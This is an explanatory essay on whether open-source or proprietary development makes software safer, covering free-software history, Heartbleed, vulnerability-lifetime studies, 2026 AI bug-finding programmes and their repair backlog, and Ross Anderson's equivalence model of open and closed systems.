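# Open-source and proprietary software development, and what the choice means for the safety of advanced AI

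## What open and proprietary development are

The owner of an open-source program, such as Linux, releases its source code, the text that programmers write, under terms that let anyone read, use, change and redistribute it. The owner of a proprietary program, such as Microsoft Windows, reserves the rights to change and redistribute it, and usually keeps the source code private. Programmers have argued for decades over which arrangement makes software safer. Around 2000, people who expected machines to become more intelligent than humans applied the same arguments to artificial intelligence (AI), and the dispute continues over AI models that anyone can download.

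### Source code, compiled programs and licences

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, usually with comments that explain to other programmers what each part is for. A processor cannot run this text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a compiled program, or binary, which consists of numbers that the processor carries out as instructions. The translation removes the comments and most of the names the programmer chose. Anyone can run a binary without the source code, but few people can work out from it how the program does its job, and changing it is even harder. Richard Stallman, the American programmer who founded the free software movement, said in *Free Software* (2001), a speech at New York University, that without the source code, even changing a program to write years with four digits is extremely hard. Skilled people can sometimes work out the design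 of a program or device from the binary or the device itself, which programmers call reverse engineering. Keeping source code private therefore slows outsiders down considerably but does not always stop them.

Copyright law by default forbids people to copy, change or distribute a program that somebody else wrote. A licence states which of these things the owner allows, and on what conditions. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), a widely used test for open-source licences, has ten requirements, and access to the source code is only one of them. The owner has to supply the code in the form a programmer would prefer to work on, so deliberately scrambled code does not count. The licence has to let people sell or give away copies and distribute modified versions, and it may not discriminate against any person, group or field of use.

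Under the ban on discrimination, an author who fears that certain people will misuse a program cannot exclude them in the licence and still call the program open source. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a definition from Stallman's movement that covers nearly the same programs, requires permission to be permanent and irrevocable as long as the user does nothing wrong.

Companies used to distribute proprietary programs mostly as binaries, but many now run the programs on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. Andy Oram, a former editor at the computer-book publisher O'Reilly, describes this change in *Drawing from the library stacks* and credits it with restoring the dominance of proprietary software just when free software seemed likely to win. Customers of these services have neither the source code nor the binary, so they have no code to reverse-engineer.

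### Reading, sharing and joining in

People use the word "open" for permission to read a program's code, for permission to change and share it, and for a development process that outsiders can join. These are easy to confuse because many well-known projects offer all three, but some programs offer only one or two.

Access to source code doesn't always include the right to share it. For example, the Digital Equipment Corporation sold an operating system called Twenex for its large computers. Stallman said in *RMS lecture at KTH (Sweden), 1986* that customers could have the source code only if they kept it secret. A customer's programmer could study the code and find a fault in it, but could not give the code to a colleague elsewhere.

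SQLite, a small database program built into larger applications, is open source but restricts outside contributions. Its developers gave up their copyright, so anyone may copy, change or sell the code for any purpose. Yet they describe the program as "Open-Source, not Open-Contribution". They refuse patches (proposed changes to the code) from anyone who has not signed an affidavit giving up copyright in the contribution, warn that the process is rarely worth the trouble for a small change, and may rewrite a suggested patch from scratch. They do this so that nobody else can later claim to own part of the program. The GNU Project likewise notes that the right to distribute modified versions of a program does not include a right to take part in someone else's project.

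For joint work without freedom to share, the best example is the early history of Unix, an operating system that belonged to the telephone company AT&T. The University of California at Berkeley paid $400 for a tape with the complete source code, and two graduate students, Bill Joy and Chuck Haley, started changing it. In 1977 Joy sent out 30 free copies of the result. Over the next six years Berkeley's version grew into a system that Garfinkel, in *Programs to the People*, a magazine profile of Stallman, judged clearly better than AT&T's own. Berkeley charged little more than the cost of copying. But anyone who wanted to run its version first had to buy a source licence from AT&T, and for a business the price of that licence rose from $17,000 in 1977 to $43,000 in 1981. People outside AT&T had improved the system substantially, and the public still had no right to it. (The example is not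 perfectly clean, since nobody can improve code without reading it. The people who did the work had access that most users lacked.)

Open development is a way of working in which outsiders can follow the work and contribute changes. A program can be open source without being developed this way. Different arguments for openness depend on different parts of it. The programmer Eric Raymond's claim that many readers will find a program's faults depends on people being able to read the code. The claim that users can repair what a vendor neglects depends on permission to change the code, and also on permission to share the changed version if one user's repair is to help others. AI adds further kinds of openness, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats openness about data, safety techniques and goals as separate kinds.

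### The printer and the movement

In the 1970s Stallman worked at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where programmers routinely shared their code. Companies had also commonly supplied source code with the programs they sold. According to Garfinkel, they began to restrict it as the software business grew because competitors could read the code and write their own versions.

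Stallman says his own objection began with a printer. The laboratory's programmers could change the software for their older printer, so they made the computer send a message about each paper jam to everyone waiting for a printout, and one of them would go and clear it. Then Xerox gave the laboratory a new laser printer that printed a page a second but jammed constantly. The programmers wanted to add the same messages, but the software had arrived only as a binary. Xerox would not give them the source code and, in Garfinkel's account, would not add the feature either. Users could wait an hour or two for a few pages. Stallman heard that someone at Carnegie Mellon University had the source code, so he went to his office and asked for a copy. The man replied that he had promised not to give him one. He had signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that gave him access to the code in return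 for keeping it secret.

The details are uncertain. Garfinkel dates the new printer's arrival to 1978, while Stallman's own account suggests about 1980. Williams (2002), in *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman, tracked down Robert Sproull, who had written the printer's software at Xerox and was the most likely candidate for the man in the office. Sproull did not recall the request, and Stallman could not remember whom he had spoken to, so the account of the conversation depends on Stallman's memory alone. It is easier to believe that Xerox refused to share the code. Brian Reid, a programmer at Carnegie Mellon at the time, told Williams that Xerox was trying to turn the printer into a commercial product and would have been "insane" to give the code away.

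The software that Stallman wanted was what programmers now call a driver, or something very close to one. A driver is the program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware. The professor who introduced him at New York University in 2001 traced Stallman's whole philosophy to the missing source code for "printer drivers". So hardware was among the movement's founding grievances, and it remained one. *The GNU Project*, a history Stallman wrote in 1998, lists manufacturers' habit of keeping hardware specifications secret first among the challenges ahead, because programmers who lack the specifications struggle to write drivers. Stallman's complaint in the printer story was that people with the skill to repair a machine lacked permission to do it, and had nothing to do with attackers or danger.

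In January 1984 Richard Stallman left his job at MIT to write GNU, a complete operating system that anyone could share. In 1985 he founded a charity, the Free Software Foundation, to support the work. By "free" he meant liberty rather than price, and he charged $150 for a tape of his text editor. He defined free software as software that users may run for any purpose, study, change, and share, with or without their changes. To protect those freedoms he devised copyleft, a licence condition that requires anyone who distributes the program, changed or unchanged, to pass on the same freedoms. He had seen computer manufacturers take the X Window System, a graphics program that MIT released without such a condition, adapt it slightly, and ship it as a binary under nondisclosure agreements. As a result, most of its users had a proprietary copy of a free program.

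By 1990, the main part GNU still lacked was a kernel, the core of an operating system, which has full control of the machine. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Finland, wrote one in 1991, called it Linux and made it free software the following year. Combined with GNU, it made a complete free operating system.

The name "open source" came later, and it has an early connection with AI. In late 1997 the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with nanotechology and AI, was holding weekly meetings on computer security. According to its retrospective, *1998*, its staff had come to see secure and reliable software as inseparable from the long-term safety of both technologies, and freely shared source code as a promising way to get it. But newcomers kept thinking "free" referred to price. Christine Peterson wanted a label that drew attention to the source code itself, as she recounts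 in *How I coined the term 'open source'*. A group of programmers and advocates settled on her suggestion at a meeting in Palo Alto that Raymond also attended, and the Open Source Initiative reports that others adopted it within months.

Stallman rejected the term "open source" and still does. He accepts that it covers roughly the same programs as "free software", but objects that its supporters argue only from practical benefits and drop the claim that users have a right to these freedoms. Evidence can support or weaken the claim that open source makes software more reliable or secure, but it matters much less to Stallman's position, since he would want software to be free even where the proprietary program worked better.

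### Security, safety and oversight

"Safer", like "open", can mean several things. Security is the protection of a system against people who attack or misuse it. Attackers usually get in through a vulnerability, which is a fault in the software that they can exploit. Safety is broader and means freedom from serious harm, including harm from a system that does something its builders did not intend, even though nobody attacked it. Oversight is the ability of people outside the development team to learn what a system does and to have it corrected or stopped.

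A lending app can be secure and still harm its users by design. Its developers might encrypt customers' records, fix every vulnerability within a day and keep out every intruder, yet design the app to steer people who are short of money into loans they cannot repay. Better security would not protect these borrowers. If the code is private and no regulator may inspect it, there is no effective oversight either.

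Scribe, a text-formatting program from the same years as the printer, is a mild real case of software containing a part that worked against some of the people running it. When Reid, who wrote Scribe, sold it to a software company in 1979, he agreed to insert what programmers called time bombs. Williams relates that these shut down freely copied versions after 90 days unless the user paid for a code. They were put there deliberately by the program's own developer, so they were neither a vulnerability nor the work of an intruder. The harm was small, and the company could say that it was only protecting its product.

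The MIT laboratory's own operating system, the Incompatible Timesharing System (ITS), gave its users a good deal of oversight and some safety with almost no security. By Stallman's account it had no security at all, and its developers wanted it that way. Anyone could read or change any file, and outsiders who connected over the network were welcome to try working on the system programs. ITS did guard against accidents by making damaging commands hard to give by mistake. It also had a "spy" feature that let anyone watch what anyone else was doing, so regular users soon noticed a visitor who caused trouble. When the laboratory moved to Twenex, it gained passwords and file protection but lost those guards. Twenex's designers had relied on security to prevent accidents too, so switching it off left users without protection against them. Stallman loved ITS and is not a neutral source. ITS also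 served a small community of people who mostly knew one another, and its approach would not survive long on today's internet.

Oversight is less closely tied to published code than advocates of openness sometimes suggest. Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister and earlier worked with Apple on its voice assistant Siri, argues in *Software Freedom as Civic Care* that users of a proprietary AI system cannot take part in repairing it, however much its developers care about them. Outsiders can only complain and wait for the next release. That is true of ordinary users, but a government could give inspectors access to private code under a duty of secrecy, much like the access Twenex's customers had. Publication alone also does not give anyone the power to stop a program. Users of SQLite can correct their own copies but have no authority over anyone else's.

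### The terms for advanced AI

Safety and security differ most sharply in predictions about machines that could do great harm without an attacker. The singularity is the predicted period of rapid change after machines exceed human intelligence and take over their own improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, was planning for such a machine around 2000. He used the term seed AI for an AI that starts below human level and improves its own design.

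Takeoff is an AI's rise from about human level to far beyond it. A hard takeoff is too fast for society to respond to. A soft takeoff is slow enough that people would have some chance to find a fault in the system and correct it along the way.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers, with or without the training code and data. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model or train it further, but nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads source code.

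An answer for one of these cases may be wrong for another. Publishing the source code of a printer driver might help its users repair it and also help an attacker find a way in. Publishing the source code of a seed AI could have quite different effects. The question is therefore how each kind of openness (permission to read, permission to change and share, or open development) affects security, safety and oversight for a given type of software.

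## Do more readers find more faults?

The best-known argument for the safety of open source is that more people can look for its faults. Eric Raymond made it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he first presented in 1997: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A bug is a mistake in a program, and a shallow one is easy for somebody to understand and fix. He named the claim Linus's Law after Torvalds, who released new versions of Linux very often for a large number of users to try. Raymond reasoned that each tester approaches a program slightly differently, so a fault that baffles one person may be plain to another. Testers with the source code can also point to the faulty lines, while users of a binary can only describe what went wrong.

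For software to become safer in the way Raymond's claim suggests, people must be able to read the code, competent people must actually read it, they must report the faults they find, and someone must fix them. Publishing the source code guarantees only that people can read it. Some proprietary software also lets customers read the code, as Twenex did. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard later applied Raymond's claim to AI, but its record on ordinary software is much longer.

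Raymond's evidence came from Linux and from fetchmail, an email program he maintained, and mostly concerned bugs that got in users' way. People find such bugs just by using the program. A vulnerability may trouble nobody for years, until an attacker uses it, so even a million users may not find it unless some of them look for it.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library (code that other programs include) that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011 its developers accepted a new feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short text and states its length, and the second sends the text back. The new code did not check that the stated length matched the text. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory,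 which could include passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site.

OpenSSL released the faulty version in March 2012. In spring 2014 Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the fault independently, within days of each other. By then about half a million websites were vulnerable. The code had been public for two years, and the missing check was a kind of mistake that C programmers know well.

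The other premises held up much better. Both finders reported the fault, and OpenSSL released a repair about a week after Google's report. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) searched recordings of network traffic from before the announcement and found no sign that anyone had used the fault. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known about the fault and kept it secret, which the agency denied.

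OpenSSL had lacked competent readers. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, wrote afterwards that the project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said that nobody had really been looking. Raymond's defenders can fairly answer that he wrote "enough" eyeballs and that OpenSSL had too few, but his claim is of little use for prediction unless someone can say beforehand how many readers are enough.

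OpenSSL's later history is a harder test, because the project received more money and attention after Heartbleed. Its own account in Infosecurity Magazine confirms the increase in investment. Yet in January 2026 OpenSSL published twelve more vulnerabilities, all found by AISLE (2026), a company that searches code with AI. Some had been there for decades, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, so human reviewers had missed them even during a decade of better funding.

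### What the studies found

One famous fault can't show how well reading code works in general. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers are known for checking their own code for security faults. They followed fifteen releases over seven and a half years and traced each reported vulnerability back to the release that introduced it. Of these vulnerabilities, 62% were already in the code when the study period began, and half of those lasted at least another 2.6 years. People did report old faults less often over time, which suggests that there were gradually fewer left to find. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, had looked for such a decline in four other operating systems and found no clear sign of one.

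OpenBSD is a favourable case for Raymond's claim because competent people do read its code, yet finding the faults still took years. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, found that vulnerabilities in a group of large open-source projects lasted more than four years on average. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven for OpenSSL. Google pays a large staff to look for faults in Chromium, which may explain the difference better than the code being public does.

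These studies include no proprietary software for comparison. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared 17 widely used open and closed packages, grouped by function, such as the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer. It found no clear difference between open and closed packages in the frequency or severity of published vulnerabilities. How thoroughly vendors fixed vulnerabilities depended more on each vendor's policy than on whether the code was open. The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either side.

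Coverity, which sold a tool for finding mistakes in source code, ran it on both open-source and proprietary code. Its report for 2013 gave 0.59 defects per thousand lines for open-source code and 0.72 for proprietary code. For 2012, the figures were 0.69 and 0.68, respectively. Using the same tool on both kinds of code makes this a better design in one respect, but the code came only from developers who had chosen to use the tool, and the tool had not caught Heartbleed.

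Code that more people work on may even have more faults. Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, examined the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat's operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files that fewer had changed. Those developers were editing the files rather than reviewing them, and files that many people edit are often complicated. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that every additional participant helps find faults.

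### Why raw counts cannot settle it

People on both sides like to compare the number of reported vulnerabilities in two programs. That number depends not only on how many faults a program has, but also on how hard people search and what the owner publishes. Suppose researchers find and report 50 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities in one program and 100 of the 200 in another. The second program looks twice as bad, but after developers fix all the reported vulnerabilities, it has 100 left and the first has 950.

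Proprietary and open-source projects also disclose faults differently. The owner of a proprietary program can fix a fault that its own staff found and never announce it, while open-source developers make their fixes in public, where others can notice and list them.

The number of vulnerabilities reported in a program can rise sharply while its code stays much the same, as happened with the encryption library wolfSSL. Between its releases of April 2025 and April 2026, the number of CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) per release grew almost geometrically. wolfSSL (2026) attributes the rise to AI tools and says that its internal searches are beginning to find fewer new faults. The company has an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, but a sudden increase in searching is a much better explanation than a mature library becoming several times worse in a year.

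Counting only severe vulnerabilities doesn't solve the problem, because people disagree about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for faults that Anthropic's Claude models had found in open-source code. Claude placed 91.5% of the faults in the top two classes, while the projects' maintainers placed 51.3% there.

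### AI models as readers

In 2026 several companies used AI models to read open-source code in bulk. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system called NOVA. NOVA reads each project's code and history, picks out possible vulnerabilities, writes a small attack to demonstrate each one, and runs the attack in a clean environment. Humans do only the final review. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that NOVA went through 3,915 projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities.

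Only 85 of these matched anything in public records, and most of those records appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA's discovery. Human readers and their earlier tools had missed or failed to publish nearly all the others. Older tools would have struggled with most of them. Fuzzers, which feed a program odd input until it crashes, have been able to find certain kinds of fault in bulk for years, but only 8% of NOVA's findings were of those kinds. The rest included many mistakes of logic, such as failing to check whether a user has permission for an action. A program with such a mistake keeps running normally, so finding it requires working out what the code was meant to do.

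The total gives a misleading picture of typical projects because 82 projects, most of them large, produced 57% of the findings, according to Zou's breakdown. The 17 projects written in PHP averaged about 160 findings each, while the 2,197 JavaScript packages averaged just over one. "Confirmed" means the fault passed Unit 42's own checks. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Unit 42 has named no affected project and published no CVE numbers, so outsiders can't verify the count. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such faults.

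The Chinese company Z.ai also reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, with an average age of 26.6 years, according to Antipov (2026) in *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5*. The oldest dated from 1981. If that average is roughly right, readers had missed these faults for decades.

New reviews find fewer faults in code that many people have already read, at least at first. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, and describes it as among the most heavily audited code in the world. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview reported five problems in its first review of curl, and only one was a vulnerability. Stenberg later brought the October release forward to fix one serious vulnerability, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 21 less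 serious ones that the same release would fix.

Tests with AI models support Raymond's idea that different readers see different faults. The software security firm Echo gave the same three open-source packages to Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with the same instructions and checks. The models produced 121 distinct possible faults in total. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and 100 appeared in just one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Unit 42 saw the same pattern across 14 projects. Its most productive model confirmed 235 vulnerabilities, 185 of which no other model found.

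Small overlap suggests that many faults remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest from a few incomplete surveys. A formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower estimate of the number that every survey missed:

((m − 1) / m) × a² / 2b

Here m is the number of surveys, a is the number of species found in exactly one survey, and b is the number found in exactly two. With Echo's figures (m = 3, a = 100, b = 20), the result is about 167, which is more than the models found combined.

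That figure is probably too high. False alarms tend to come from one model at a time, which inflates a, and Echo tested only the findings that the models had rated high or critical. Of 55 such findings, 42 passed an automated test, and no maintainer had confirmed them. Echo also ran each model only once. When Snyk (2026), another security company, ran identical scans with Claude five times, 80 of the 161 findings that its own conventional scanner had not listed appeared in only one run. Some of the disagreement between Echo's models may therefore be chance, and running one model again might also have turned up new candidates.

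Different searchers do sometimes meet. AISLE reported one OpenSSL vulnerability in January 2026, and Anthropic reported the same one 63 days later. Even so, the evidence fits Raymond better than Heartbleed did. More readers, and especially different ones, do find more faults. They have also become cheap: Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, gives the cost of searching all three of Echo's packages as $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos. (AI models can analyse compiled programs too, so proprietary code also has new readers.)

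### Reports, judgement and repair

Raymond wrote that Torvalds considered finding a problem harder than understanding it. For vulnerabilities in open-source code, finding them now seems to be the easier part. Anthropic (2026) gives the most detailed figures. As of November 2, 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, including 3,225 that it sent without outside review. Maintainers had repaired 629 of those reported, or about one in eight.

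In June the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, had cited 1,596 reports and 97 repairs from the same source. So maintainers repaired over 500 vulnerabilities in the following months, and the share they had repaired doubled. But the number still unrepaired rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

The share of repairs is low partly because many reports are recent. Maintainers commonly get 90 days before a finder publishes the details, and Anthropic added thousands of findings to its public ledger between September and November. The count is also disputed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Garrity found only 217 entries marked as fixed in that ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates. By either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found.

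Maintainers' accounts suggest that most of the delay comes before repair, when someone has to decide whether a report describes a real vulnerability. OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. Of the roughly 400 reports it received over twelve months, 43 led to a published CVE. The project says in Infosecurity Magazine that a false report takes about as much expert attention as a true one, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that a fault can't be exploited than to show that it can.

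Stenberg's experience is similar. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he describes an earlier wave of AI reports that cited functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. On February 1 he ended curl's rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. The reports then improved, but well-made reports take longer to judge. He says that assessing each report takes hours to days, and that the repair is usually quick once he has confirmed the problem.

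Anthropic says human review slows its reporting, and outside firms had reviewed only about one in six of its candidate faults. The company has confirmed many faults that it has not yet reported because it lacks the people to do so, which means Raymond's premise that people report what they find does not fully hold here. Nobody is hiding these faults for an attack, but the maintainers still don't know about them.

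When reports are passed on unchecked, the maintainers have to do the checking. In November curl received 45 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans projects at their maintainers' request and leaves the checking to them. Stenberg had analysed 34 when he gave his verdict. He had confirmed six vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and found that 19 of the reports did not describe vulnerabilities. This is a much lower share than the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, but the two figures cover different reports and measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% includes duplicates and faults that a maintainer would choose not to fix. A firm can therefore be right that a bug exists even when the maintainer is right that no attacker could use it.

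In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft checked AI bug findings before sending them to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the companies cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* puts the starting number at 9,791 and adds that each report came with a proposed repair. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, a far higher share than in Anthropic's programme. But six projects is a very small sample, and the results don't separate the benefit of the checking from that of the proposed repairs.

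The password-manager company 1Password tested whether AI could also write the repairs. It asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent vulnerabilities in open-source programs, 540 times per model for each vulnerability, and discarded 400 attempts in which a model had apparently looked up the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 patches closed the vulnerability without harming anything else. Another 20.1% closed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. Wrong guidance cut the share of clean repairs to 15%, and correct guidance raised it only to 31%. The researchers had expected more than 67%.

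The study used hard cases, in which every repair had to change several parts of a program. Keith Hoodlet, a co-author, told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they chose vulnerabilities less than two months old so that the models could not have memorised the answers. CyberScoop notes that the study left out newer models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1Password accepts that its cost limits and default settings may have reduced the models' performance. AISLE has had better results with its own system, and says that OpenSSL accepted its repairs for half of the faults it found in OpenSSL's code.

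Even at a 26% success rate, writing patches is cheap. An attempt cost between $2 and $3 on average, so a clean repair would cost about $10. Recognising the one good patch among three bad ones is harder, because it takes someone who knows what the program is supposed to do. Maintainers need the same knowledge to judge a report. For most projects, then, the limit seems to be expert judgement rather than repair. Some projects are exceptions. According to an Anthropic passage reproduced on longform.social, some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A finished patch also doesn't protect users until they install it, which Zou says takes organisations 55 days on average.

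Few people have this judgement, and they are tired. Curl stopped accepting security reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that worthless AI contributions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. Exhaustion is also a security problem, since the person who planted a backdoor in the compression program xz first won the trust of an overworked maintainer. In March, AI companies and other technology firms gave $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with the reports, a modest sum across thousands of projects.

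OpenSSL argues that a commercial software company with a large security team may be able to handle a volume of reports that would overwhelm a small open-source project. Proprietary developers may therefore have an advantage in repairing faults, the stage that now matters most, if they choose to pay for the staff. The big scans of 2026 covered open-source code, so they provide no comparable figures on how quickly proprietary developers fix faults. An open-source project can get the same help if the companies that depend on it lend it engineers, who can start work without anyone's permission because the code is public.

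## Does published source help attackers as much as defenders?

Attackers can read open-source code too, and they can search it for flaws with the same AI models its maintainers use. Publication therefore makes software more secure only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Advocates of openness often cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from 19th-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

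### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army's cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share. If the enemy captures the key, the army can pick a new one the same day, but replacing a whole cipher takes much longer. Cryptographers still follow this principle, and the ciphers that protect internet traffic are public.

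Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key. They can follow the principle without publishing the design, since keeping it private doesn't weaken a cipher that would be secure if published. Cryptographers publish ciphers because they trust a cipher more after many experts have tried and failed to break it.

Most software also has no equivalent of a key to protect it. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) points out that adding a single bit to a key takes the defender almost no effort and doubles the attacker's work. He considers computer security in general much more balanced, with new attacks and new defences following each other quickly. An unknown vulnerability is a kind of secret, but developers can't replace it as they would a key, because they don't know it exists.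 Such a vulnerability can also expose the keys themselves, as Heartbleed did without breaking any of OpenSSL's ciphers.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to depend on secrecy, but it does not show that a program with many undiscovered faults becomes safer when its owner publishes the code.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, a 2002 paper, argued that under fairly ordinary assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Anderson was a security engineer at Cambridge, and he started from what engineers already knew about testing. Testers find the easy faults first, and after that each new fault takes longer. A large system needs roughly 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures. In other words, the failure rate falls in proportion to the testing time:

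failure rate ≈ K / t

Here t is the time testers have spent so far, and K is lower when the original code is better. For security, a "failure" is the discovery of a vulnerability, so the same formula gives the rate at which an attacker will find vulnerabilities.

The formula may look too pessimistic, because the chance that any one fault survives testing falls exponentially. If a fault turns up at a rate of ε per hour, it survives t hours with probability e^(−εt). But a large program has faults with a huge range of rates. Anderson's appendix shows that in a long-tested program their number at each rate is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so there are many more rare faults than common ones. Adding up the rates of all the surviving faults gives

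∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

Now suppose the owner hides the source from everyone who searches, which makes each fault λ times harder to find. Every rate ε becomes ε/λ, for the testers as well as for the attackers:

∫ (ε/λ) × (K/ε) × e^(−εt/λ) dε = (K/λ) × (λ/t) = K/t

When the source is closed, attackers search λ times more slowly, which divides the failure rate by λ. But the testers also searched more slowly and left more faults behind, which multiplies the rate by λ and cancels the reduction.

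For example, take K = 100, t = 1,000,000 hours and λ = 10. If everyone has the source, the failure rate is 100/1,000,000 per hour, and an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a vulnerability. If nobody has it, the testers find only as many faults in a million hours as they would in 100,000 hours with the source, which leaves about 230 more faults in the program (100 × ln 10). An attacker with the source could then find a fault in about 1,000 hours, but one without it works ten times more slowly and so again needs about 10,000 hours.

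| Who searches with the source | Attacker's expected time to find a fault |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 100,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 1,000 hours |

The last row could describe a program whose testers had only the binary, and whose source code then leaked.

(Anderson's notation has two slips. The 2002 paper at one point multiplies by λ in the exponent where it should divide, although the formula that follows is right. The sums in the main text also leave out the factor ε, which the integral in the appendix includes. Neither slip affects the result.)

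*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson's later and longer version, states the assumptions more fully. The program must have enough faults for statistics to apply. The faults must be independent and follow the same distribution, people must find them at random, and developers must fix each one immediately. Anderson compared the result to a theorem showing that, under ideal conditions, very different auction rules raise the same amount of money. In practice, governments that sold mobile-phone spectrum under slightly different rules raised hugely different sums. He wanted his theorem to direct attention to the conditions that matter in practice, and he stressed that he had not proved open and closed systems equally secure in the real world.

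### Where the symmetry breaks

The most obvious exception is that a proprietary developer's own staff have the source when attackers don't. Anderson considered this in 2002 and thought the advantage would be small. A company might pay dozens of people to test a product for a year and then release a trial version to tens of thousands of outsiders, who have only the binary. He argued that even if an hour of testing with the source were worth 100 hours without it (λ = 100), the outsiders would soon contribute far more than the staff. Suppose 30 employees test for 2,000 hours each. Their 60,000 hours are worth 6 million hours without the source. If 30,000 outsiders use the program for 2,000 hours each, they contribute 60 million hours. The staff's access to the source then makes an attack only about 10% slower than it would be if everyone had the source.

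Anderson's 2002 list of exceptions also includes vendors who delay repairs. According to an earlier study he cites, IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating system the eighth time somebody reported them. Anderson's own group once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing over which department was to blame. He thought vendors might fix little without the threat of eventual publication. Delay is worse for users of proprietary software because they can't repair it themselves, but open-source maintainers fall behind too, as they did with Anthropic's reports.

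Attackers can also choose where to search, and they need only one fault. Anderson doubted that volunteers would give the Linux drivers for smartcards as much attention as a hostile government might. He imagined a program with a million faults, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searched for a million hours would find roughly 1,000, but would have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding the attacker's.

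Anderson used this example to show that a large number of rare faults favours attackers in general. Hiding the source also works in this case. With λ = 10, the attacker would need 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, while the defender would find about 900 fewer faults out of a million, which hardly matters. K/t doesn't apply to such a program because testing barely reduces the failure rate. The mixed results of Rescorla and of Ozment and Schechter are consistent with both K/t and this example.

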